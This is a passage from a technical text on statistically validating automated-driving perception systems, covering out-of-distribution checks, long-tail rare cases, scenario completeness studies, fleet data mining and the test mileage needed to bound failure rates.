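A car can also check its inputs as it drives, which is called out-of-distribution detection. If the check works, it supports the claim that the system operates only where its data apply. SMIRK does this with a second network, an autoencoder that rebuilds images poorly if they differ from those it learned from. Other methods measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images, or use the detector's own confidence. Hodge and colleagues call a check that is part of the network a filter, and a separate program around it a wrapper. A wrapper is more independent but takes more computing.

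Hodge and colleagues want developers to set a measurable requirement for this check, stated as a rate of false alarms at a given rate of correct ones. At ten images a second, a check that rejects 5% of familiar images would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. Developers can reduce these by having the car wait for several alarms in a row, but it then reacts more slowly. They also have to decide how the car responds, for example by slowing down, handing over to a driver or stopping.

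Checking during operation for conditions unlike the data can have a large benefit. Suppose 1% of encounters take place in such conditions, and the detector misses 20% of pedestrians there. These encounters add 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate. If the check catches 90% of them and the car then behaves safely, they add only 0.02 points. But the encounters the check doesn't catch may be the harder ones. If the detector misses half the pedestrians in those, they add 0.05 points.

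A network can handle some unfamiliar images safely and fail on familiar ones. SMIRK missed people at the edge of the picture on ordinary scripted walks, much like those it had trained on, so a check for unfamiliarity is unlikely to flag them. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat the accuracy of such a check as a measure of safety. They also report that new inputs are hardest to recognise when they are close to the training data, that errors in training labels make detection worse, and that no method was best across all datasets and networks in a comparison of several common ones.

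When a change is slow, such as a camera ageing, each image may look acceptable while the average drifts, so developers have to compare whole weeks of images with the training data. No check of the inputs can detect a pure concept shift, because the images are the same as before and only the right answer has changed.

Some researchers want the network to adapt as well as raise an alarm. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let driving networks adjust about 0.11% of their parameters while processing recorded drives, without labels. On images with severe artificial disturbances, this reversed on average 36% of the increase in distance error and 30% of the increase in collision rate. The method keeps an adjustment only if the adjusted network would have predicted the car's latest position better. In the nuScenes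 tests a human had driven the car, so that position was a good reference. If the network were driving, the reference would be its own movements, and a mistake it had just made could be treated as correct. The adjusted network would also differ from the one the developers had tested.

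## Rare cases and situations not yet seen

Even if the place, season and camera stay the same, a car keeps encountering situations that are missing from its data. A pedestrian detector trained on thousands of adults and children may encounter a man on stilts or someone carrying a mattress. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each very rare, after the shape of a graph that ranks kinds from most to least common.

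Rare kinds of encounter can together cause most of the remaining failures. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds and each makes up one encounter in 100,000, so that together they make up 1% of encounters. If a pedestrian detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the rare kinds and 0.01% in all others, the rare kinds cause about five of every six misses. Yet each rare kind causes only one miss in two million encounters. An industrial automation specialist whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed said that such cases "are drowned in the signal of the average".

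### How long a rare situation takes to turn up

If a situation has probability p in each independent encounter, n encounters all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small chance δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and n is about 3/p. If a situation makes up one encounter in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 encounters to see it at least once with 95% confidence, and about 460,000 with 99% confidence. The 299 encounters without a miss that support a 1% limit come from the same calculation.

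The formula applies to one particular kind. If developers want at least one example of each of 1,000 kinds that are all this rare, they need about 990,000 encounters for 95% confidence. One example of each is far too few for a test, and collecting 299 independent examples of a single kind would take about 30 million encounters on average.

### The chance that the next clip shows something new

To use the waiting-time formula, developers need p, and nobody knows the probability of something that has never appeared. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, found a way to estimate the total probability of everything unseen. Let n be the number of recorded clips and N₁ the number of kinds that appear in exactly one of them. Then

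chance that the next clip shows a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

If 10,000 clips contain 50 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 0.5%, or one new kind in about 200 clips.

A kind of situation with probability p is missing from the first n clips and then appears in the next one with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. The sum of this over all kinds is the chance that the next clip shows a new kind. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in the first n clips is the sum of np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is nearly equal to the first sum, so the method can estimate the chance of a new kind from the number of kinds seen once, without knowing the individual probabilities.

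The estimate varies by chance. If another 20 kinds appear exactly twice, its standard error is about √(50 + 2 × 20) / 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points.

The 0.5% estimate also applies only if the next clip comes from the same mix of places, seasons and times as the first 10,000. Clips collected in summer give no estimate for winter. The clips must also be independent. If a crew films the same man on stilts ten times at a street festival, he counts as a kind seen ten times and is left out of N₁, although the crew met him only once. Counting festivals or drives instead of clips avoids this.

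People also have to agree on what counts as a kind. If annotators treat "person with an umbrella" as one kind, 40 clips of umbrellas add nothing to N₁. If they treat each colour and pattern as a separate kind, the same clips could add 40 and raise the estimate from 0.5% to 0.9%. The finer count is right only if the detector responds differently to different umbrellas.

A new kind of situation does not always cause a failure, as with the children in SMIRK's test. For a safety argument, developers can count kinds of hazard (situations in which the system did something dangerous) and divide by miles driven instead of by number of clips.

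### Ten kinds of hazard or a thousand

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated cars, has pointed out that finding and fixing hazards one by one works badly if the tail is heavy, with the risk spread over a very large number of kinds. Compare two places where a car meets a hazard at the same total rate, 10⁻⁵ per mile. In Fewtown there are 10 kinds, each with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per mile. In Manytown there are 1,000 kinds, each with a rate of 10⁻⁸. The developers drive a number of miles and then fix every kind they have seen. The share of the hazard that remains is e^(−rate × miles):

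| Miles driven before the fixes | Hazard left in Fewtown | Hazard left in Manytown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100 million | Practically none | 37% |
| 460 million | Practically none | 1% |

In its first million miles, the car has about ten hazardous encounters in either Fewtown or Manytown. In Fewtown they belong to about six kinds, and fixing those removes almost two thirds of the danger. In Manytown the developers find and fix about ten kinds, which takes more work and removes 1% of the danger.

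Developers can use the incident log to tell which place they are in. The Good-Turing estimate predicts how much hazard will remain after the fixes by dividing the number of kinds of incident seen exactly once by the miles driven. In Fewtown, about 3.7 kinds would appear once on average, and dividing by a million miles gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or 37% of the original rate. In Manytown, about 9.9 kinds would appear once, which gives 99%. The estimate is very rough with only ten incidents, but a log in which hardly any incidents resemble each other suggests that much of the hazard will remain.

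These figures assume that every fix works and creates no new hazard, which retraining does not guarantee.

In Manytown, developers need remedies that each work for many kinds of rare case. For example, Burton and Herd advise that a system should detect every obstacle, human or not. Such a rule could prevent a collision with a man on stilts even if nobody had listed that case.

Waymo says that its robotaxis handle "one in a million events" every week, which is plausible for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. The company had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. After that distance in Manytown, a fleet would on average still not have encountered about 135 of the 1,000 kinds. Waymo also says that nobody can find every edge case on the road.

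### Studies that ask whether enough scenarios were collected

Car makers sort traffic into scenario types, such as "cut-in" or "lane change", and test each type in simulation. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask when developers can stop looking for more types. They treat the problem like collecting football stickers, where a fan buys packets until no picture is missing. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type to the known ones, give it a probability, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared.

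They tried this on four sets of types. Three are invented, and one uses frequencies that other researchers derived from US driving data. The last row of this table applies the waiting-time formula to the hypothetical type alone. All figures are for 95% confidence.

| Set of types | Rarest known type | Samples if the new type has probability 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 types | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
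| Motorway, 45 types | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types (US data) | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 types | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Formula | – | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

Most results match the formula, so developers could skip the simulation. The fourth row is an exception because its set contains fifteen known types with probabilities of 0.0001 to 0.0005. Most of the 46,007 samples go to finding those types again, which doesn't help developers who already have them. The two motorway figures in the last column are about 11% too high. A probability of 0.000009 would give the same figures, so the cause may be a rounding error.

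Hauer and colleagues conclude that a developer with 50,000 samples of motorway traffic can be 99% sure that their list of traffic types is missing none with a probability of 0.0001 or more. This would follow if the developer had fixed the list first and then seen nothing new in 50,000 further samples. But some of the 45 types in the example were discovered during those 50,000 samples, and a list drawn from the data always matches the data. If there were 100 types with a probability of 0.0001 each, the chance of having missed any particular one after 50,000 samples would be 0.7%, but the chance of having missed at least one would be 49%.

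They also acknowledge that the method assumes independent samples, that nobody knows how to choose the probability of the hypothetical type, and that collecting more data in flat country will not reveal what happens in the mountains.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to real recordings. They trained a network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes from highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones, into categories. For a hypothetical type with a probability of 0.001, the method required 3,853 samples with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253, so the 9,841 scenes would be enough only with 64 categories.

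Roßberg and colleagues say that this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of types does not matter, but the contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the city set with 30 types behaved the same way. A category with one scene out of 9,841 has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, for which the formula gives about 29,500 samples, close to the result for 128 categories. Very rare categories raise the number of samples required, and splitting the data more finely produces them.

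Finer categories have the advantage that the scenes within each one are more alike. But Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories, so whether the data are judged complete depends on the number developers pick. The researchers also balanced the scenes so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. As a result, the category frequencies and the sample sizes calculated from them don't reflect real traffic.

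de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories from highD. They attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane ahead", and found at least 10 scenarios for every pairing of tag and category. They then asked whether the scenarios accounted for everything in the recordings. At about 25% of moments, no scenario was under way. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised the share of moments covered from about 75% to 100%.

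As they point out, a single category called "driving on a motorway" could also reach 100% coverage while leaving out almost everything important. False detections of scenarios can raise the score too. None of their tags describes weather, light or pedestrians, so full coverage here would provide no evidence about a pedestrian detector in the rain.

Another approach is to look for gaps in the data on a known kind of manoeuvre. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) estimate the probability distribution of the quantities that describe a manoeuvre and use it to calculate how complete the data are. They tested the method on artificial data with a known distribution and then on real driving. This measure can show when more recordings would no longer change the estimated distribution of, say, braking strength. But the estimate can be accurate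 for ordinary braking and still uncertain for the few extreme cases, which matter most for safety.

Even with a complete catalogue of scenarios, developers would still have a great deal of testing to do. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* estimates, under certain assumptions, that validation requires about ten times as many scenarios as developers can feasibly simulate.

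### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer files a recall for a safety defect even if the remedy is a software update. Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 concerned flooded roads, freeway construction zones and school buses. Anyone could have named these situations before the first test drive, and a catalogue with one entry for each would have looked complete. Counting new kinds of situation with that catalogue would have given no warning, because another school bus would not have counted as new. A useful catalogue has to separate the versions of a situation that the car handles from those that it does not, such as a bus seen from the opposite lane or at a junction.

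### Finding rare cases in a fleet's recordings

Developers can shorten the wait by recording from many cars and keeping only the interesting parts. A fleet trigger is a rule in the car's software that saves a recording when a specific event occurs, such as when the driver brakes hard or when radar and camera give conflicting readings. Developers can write rules for known triggering conditions, but a rule based on the car's reaction can also catch conditions that nobody has listed. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) argues that recordings of emergency reactions and unexpected driver takeovers can come only from customers' cars.

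In a system like SMIRK, the car could save a clip whenever the second network rejects an image. This would collect unfamiliar scenes but few of the detector's failures on familiar ones.

Triggers greatly reduce review time even if most of the clips they save are useless. Suppose an event happens once in a million miles, and a trigger catches 90% of such events but also fires falsely once every 1,000 miles. A million miles then yields about 1,000 false clips and, on average, 0.9 real ones. Reviewing them at a minute per clip takes about 17 hours, while the full recordings, at 30 miles per hour, would last about 33,000 hours.

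Developers can also search recordings they already have. A network maps each clip and a text query, such as "person in a wheelchair at night", to embeddings in the same space, and the search returns the clips closest to the query. The query can also be a clip, in which case the search returns similar scenes. As with coverage measured in an embedding, the results depend on which differences the network's embeddings capture.

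Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, combines these methods in a tool called Meteor. According to CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article that presents the company's own account, Meteor works through millions of hours of driving in these steps:

1. It finds a failure, such as an undetected obstacle on the road.
2. It proposes a cause, for instance that the network gives low priority to small, low objects that blend into the road surface.
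3. It writes search queries and retrieves similar scenes.
4. It tests whether the system fails in those scenes too.
5. If so, it selects examples for further training.

A second tool, Genario, rebuilds the failure as a synthetic scene and varies the obstacle, the light and the weather. A practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues warned that with this approach, synthetic examples generated from a few real ones cluster around them, so the dataset grows without reaching the boundary between classes.

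Meteor is designed to ignore events that rarely recur, because they have little training value. This makes sense in Fewtown, where failures repeat. In Manytown, most of the risk comes from failures that have occurred once or never, and a tool that looks for repetition will find few of them unless the proposed cause is broad enough to connect failures that look different. For example, "low objects that blend into the road" could cover a tyre, a dead animal and a fallen branch.

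The article gives no figures for how much Meteor or Genario reduced failures. Sakaridis and colleagues' Swiss images show that targeted data can help a great deal, but the researchers already knew which conditions to record. To measure the gain from mining, developers would train one copy of the network on mined clips and another on the same number of random clips, and compare the two on separate examples of the mined situations and on ordinary driving.

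Waymo uses a program called the Critic to look for undesirable behaviour in the millions of miles its cars drive each week and in a much larger volume of simulated driving. Engineers can then concentrate on the most complex cases. A program like this finds only behaviour that it recognises as undesirable, so people still need to review some of the drives it passed.

### Why a mined set does not give a failure rate

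A mined set overrepresents failures if developers built it by searching for failures. If they collect 500 clips because the detector struggled in them, and it misses the pedestrian in 200, that 40% is not an estimate of how often it misses pedestrians on the road.

Searching by content can also err in the other direction, by underestimating the miss rate. Suppose a fleet's recordings contain 10,000 encounters with wheelchair users at night, half under street lamps and half in the dark. The detector misses 2% of the people under lamps and 20% of those in the dark, so its true miss rate is 11%. A text search finds 4,000 of the well-lit encounters (80%) but only 1,000 of the dark ones (20%). The detector misses 280 people in these 5,000 encounters, or 5.6%, which is about half the true rate.

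Reweighting can correct the result if developers know the chance that each encounter had of entering the set. Suppose the cars save every encounter with hard braking and a random one in 1,000 of the others. The developers review 200 encounters with hard braking and find 4 misses, then review 5,000 of the others and find 3. Each of the others stands for 1,000, so the estimated miss rate is

(4 + 3 × 1,000) / (200 + 5,000 × 1,000) ≈ 0.06%

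The raw share, 7 misses in 5,200 encounters, is 0.13%, more than twice as high.

This correction works because every encounter had some chance of being saved. If only hard braking triggered a recording, the data would never include a pedestrian whom the detector missed but who waited at the kerb, so that nobody had to brake. Weighting cannot make up for encounters that had no chance of being saved. The random recordings therefore matter even though nearly all of them are uneventful. They also limit the precision of the result, because the 0.06% depends almost entirely on three misses.

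## What failure rate a finite test can support

A test without failures supports only an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 will usually get through 300 encounters without a miss. The limit depends on the number of independent samples and on the confidence the developers want.

### Tests with no failures, one or two

The calculation is the same as for how long a rare situation takes to turn up, with a failure in place of the situation. If a system fails with probability p on each independent sample, a limit at 95% confidence requires

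(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Conversely, n samples without a failure support a limit of about 3/n, the zero-failure bound.

If the system fails once or twice, the test has to be longer to support the same limit on the failure rate. Let m = np be the expected number of failures if the failure rate equals the limit p. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.7. The chance of at most two is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2), which falls to 5% when m is about 6.3.

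| Limit to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any small p | 3.0/p | 4.7/p | 6.3/p |
| 1% of encounters | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% of encounters | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

The last row is a common requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

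Developers have to decide before the test how many failures to allow. Allowing some makes the test longer, but a good detector is more likely to pass. A detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians has a 74% chance of missing none in 299 encounters, but a 97% chance of missing at most two in 628.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% probability of being safe. If 100 teams each test a detector that misses slightly more than 1% of pedestrians, about five will pass the 299-encounter test and wrongly conclude that their detectors miss at most 1%.

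### Driving until a car has matched a human

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this to self-driving cars. Their benchmarks were the US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show three things at 95% confidence. The years in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

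| To show that the cars' rate … | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| is at most the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| lies within 20% of an estimate, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| is lower than the human rate, if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

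The 275 million miles come from the zero-failure bound, 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This test requires the fewest miles of the three, but a car only as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of passing it by driving that far without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

The second row follows from the width of a confidence interval. After x deaths, the interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate to either side, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. The third row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and cars 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 99 deaths over the distance in that row. Nobody could run such a test before releasing the cars. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

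Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, which makes their required mileages too low. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matches today's drivers may not match those on the road when the test ends. Their benchmark also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. A car restricted to city streets in good weather needs a benchmark for that kind of driving.

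They concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car's death rate is low enough. Their fleet of 100 was larger than any they knew of in 2016. Robotaxi fleets now drive much farther, but in public service, after someone has already judged them safe enough.

### Two arguments from 1993

Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion for aircraft two decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, called failure rates above 10⁻³ per hour low reliability, rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ moderate, and rates below 10⁻⁷ ultrareliable. They argued that statistical methods work for low and moderate reliability but not for ultrareliability.

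Butler and Finelli assume that testers treat the software as a black box, run it under actual operating conditions and count its failures. They also assume that every input has the same chance of causing a failure. If that chance changed during a flight, the testers would need more data. For a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the average time to the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours. One copy of the system would take more than a million years to accumulate that many hours, and 10,000 copies together would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

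Even part of the moderate range is impractical to test. By the zero-failure bound, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour requires 30 million hours of testing without a failure, which would take 100 copies running continuously 34 years.

They also considered two possible ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from a trend fitted to data from an experiment in which each bug fix lowered a program's failure rate. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years.

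The other approach was to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely not show a joint failure. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute independence but can never confirm it at ultrareliable levels.

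Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assumed that the software fails at a constant but unknown rate, that the tests resemble real use, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To have a 50% chance of lasting a billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion hours without one. Someone who is already confident in the program needs less testing, but then most of their final confidence comes from that prior opinion, which needs its own evidence.

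Fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the frequent faults show up first. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out seems to be another long test.

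Littlewood and Strigini thought a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour was meaningful. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it gives about a 10% chance that a particular critical system ever fails catastrophically. But they argued that nobody could show before operation that a system meets the target. They thought the failure record could support only fairly modest claims, and cited a British nuclear guideline under which assessors never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 independent test demands without a failure.

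Later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate that testing can support. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say they never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the expected outputs are correct. For a pedestrian detector, the expected outputs are the labels.

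Some engineers have used the 1993 argument to defend aviation rules that require good development practice but no demonstrated failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, since good practice does not guarantee an extremely low failure rate either. They prefer an argument that shows how limited the confidence is. The international standard IEC 61508 for safety-related control systems recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

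### A million frames that count as 10,000

The zero-failure bound applies to independent samples, but most perception tests consist of video. If a test has N frames in clips of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same clip, the effective sample size is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a million frames in clips of 200 and a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same clip, the divisor is 100.5, so the million frames are equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones. If the detector misses nobody, the test supports an upper limit on the miss rate of 3 in 10,000 frames, compared with 3 in a million if all the frames were independent.

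A correlation of 0.5 can arise, for example, if the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame of most clips but misses it in half the frames of a few bad ones. None of the 5,000 test clips was bad, so the zero-failure bound allows up to 3 in 5,000 clips to be bad. Since the detector misses half the frames in those clips, the bound is again 3 in 10,000 frames.

At this correlation, a clip counts as at most two independent frames however long it lasts, so developers need more clips rather than longer ones. At ten images a second, 5,000 clips amount to only 28 hours of driving. If a crew recorded them all in one city in one week, the clips are not independent of one another either.

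Developers cannot estimate the correlation from a test that had no misses. They can estimate it from an earlier version's misses, but the new version may fail differently. Counting whole encounters is safer, or whole people, streets or days if the claim is about new ones.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs usually change gradually, so once they reach a region where the software fails, they tend to stay there for a while. An error may also corrupt the software's stored state and make the next error more likely, or the surroundings may become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. Salako and Zhao also found that in some cases a test with a few failures gives more confidence than one with none, probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while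 a test without failures gives no information about it.

### Changes in conditions, versions and plans

A test also supports a weaker claim if its conditions differ from those of use. Suppose 2% of real encounters happen at night but only 0.2% of test encounters do. A test of 3,000 encounters then includes six at night. If the detector misses nobody, the simple formula gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall miss rate. But six night encounters without a miss are compatible with a night miss rate of up to 39%, which alone would add 0.8 percentage points to the overall miss rate in use.

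Changing the system can restart the count of failure-free miles. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developers install a retrained network every month, a month without a death supports an upper limit no lower than 164 deaths per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a fatal crash would probably force a redesign that makes the earlier mileage obsolete.

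Developers sometimes have grounds for keeping the old count. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest that a constant rate can be a reasonable approximation if a simple safety monitor without machine learning prevents most accidents, because changes to the network then have little effect on the whole car. But a retrained network makes different errors, and the monitor may not catch the new ones as well as the old. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect the rate to change after thorough retraining or a move to another country.

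The result also becomes too favourable if developers keep testing until it looks good. Suppose they plan for 299 encounters, see one miss, and carry on to 473. After a second miss they continue to 628, and after a third to 773. Each of these four tests, planned on its own, has a 5% chance of passing a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians, but the chance that such a detector passes at least one of them is about 11%. As with repeated use of a sealed test set, developers can correct for this by planning the attempts in advance and making each one stricter.

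### From misses per frame to hazards per hour

If any wrong output could cause an accident, a detector processing ten images a second would have to make fewer than three errors in a trillion frames to meet a target of one hazard in 10 million hours. No detector comes close to that, but a braking system can tolerate occasional errors if it uses a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object in successive frames and predicts where it will appear next. One missed frame then does not make the system lose track of a pedestrian.

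In this invented example, a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 100 hours. It can brake in time if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of five frames during the last half second. To stay within one hazard in 10 million hours, the car may fail to brake in time in at most one of every 100,000 such encounters.

If SMIRK's detector misses each image independently with probability p, it misses five in a row with probability p⁵. When p is 10%, that is one in 100,000, so the detector can miss the pedestrian in one frame in ten on average and still rarely miss five in a row. If one miss makes the next more likely, the calculation also needs the probability q that a miss follows a miss, as in the model that Salako and Zhao use. The probability of five misses in a row is then p × q⁴.

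| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Permitted miss rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Same as after a detection (independent misses) | 10% |
| 50% | 0.016% |
| 90% | 0.0015% |
| 100% (misses last for the whole encounter) | 0.001% |

If the detector never recognises a particular coat, the tracker has no detections to link, and the requirement on a single frame is 10,000 times stricter than if misses were independent across frames.

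The average miss rate per frame hardly shows the difference. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames at random, but in one encounter in 10,000 it misses the pedestrian in every frame. Those encounters raise its average miss rate only from 10% to 10.01%, but they increase its rate of failed encounters elevenfold.

A tracker that brakes after a single detection will also brake for many false ones, so developers usually require more than one. If the detector must find the pedestrian in three of the five frames, the permitted rate of independent misses falls from 10% to 1%. A camera-only system with false detections in 0.1% of frames would produce 36 an hour. If they are independent and the car brakes only after three in a row, it brakes unnecessarily about once in 28,000 hours. If they instead come from shadows that each last ten frames, it brakes unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour.

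Frames here are like the voting programs in Butler and Finelli's argument. Testers can easily show that the detector misses fewer than 10% of frames, but inferring a rate of one failed encounter in 100,000 from that requires misses to be independent across frames, which the test did not establish. Measuring the rate of failed encounters directly takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 100 hours, that is 30 million hours of driving, the same as the zero-failure bound gives for a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

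Developers can shorten this by testing only the dangerous encounters. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. If a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could demonstrate a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over ten hours of operation. Cars also rarely need emergency braking. A crew staging one encounter every five minutes would need 25,000 hours to stage 300,000, or almost three years around the clock. A simulator could do it much faster, but it would have to include pedestrians wearing the coats that cause a real detector to miss them.

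## Evidence added to testing: prior knowledge, near misses and fleet mileage

Few developers can stage 300,000 encounters with pedestrians or drive 275 million miles without a death before they release a car. They can justify less testing by drawing on existing reasons to trust the system, by learning from near misses as well as accidents, or by testing dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. After release, they can compare the fleet's crashes with those of human drivers. Each method adds an assumption, and its result is only as strong as the reasons for that assumption.

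### Starting with some confidence

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the system's possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. If the test shows few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete distribution in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao and colleagues (2020) require the assessor to justify only two statements:

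- With probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- The failure rate is certainly not below a floor, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

Many priors agree with these statements. Their theorem finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the rate is below a claimed limit p, where p is higher than ε. For a test without failures, this prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate at the limit p. After n miles,

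confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For 95% confidence, this gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

In their example, p is the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is one hundredth of that rate. They report the 10% and 90% rows of this table, and the others follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
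| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |
| Zero-failure bound, with no prior | 275 million |

The method saves miles only if the assessor is at least 50% sure, before any road test, that the car's death rate is no higher than ε, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. If the assessor is already 95% sure, the prior replaces the road test entirely. No amount of driving without a death can support a limit below ε, because the prior gives no reason to believe in one.

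After a single death, an assessor who started 90% confident needs about 1.6 billion miles by the same theorem, up from 69 million, while the ordinary calculation goes from 275 million to 435 million. The most cautious prior now puts the 90% on the floor, the lowest death rate considered possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. With a floor of 10⁻¹¹, the requirement would be about 710 million miles, so a careless choice of floor can more than double the mileage.

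### Doubts about the tests

The theorem assumes that the miles are independent. Salako and Zhao allow a small probability that the outcomes are positively correlated, and confidence can then fall as successful tests accumulate.

In their example, a system passes 100,000 tests without failure, and the goal is a rate of one failure in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they support an upper limit of 4.7 failures in 100,000 at 99% confidence. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the limit rises to one failure in ten, about 2,000 times higher.

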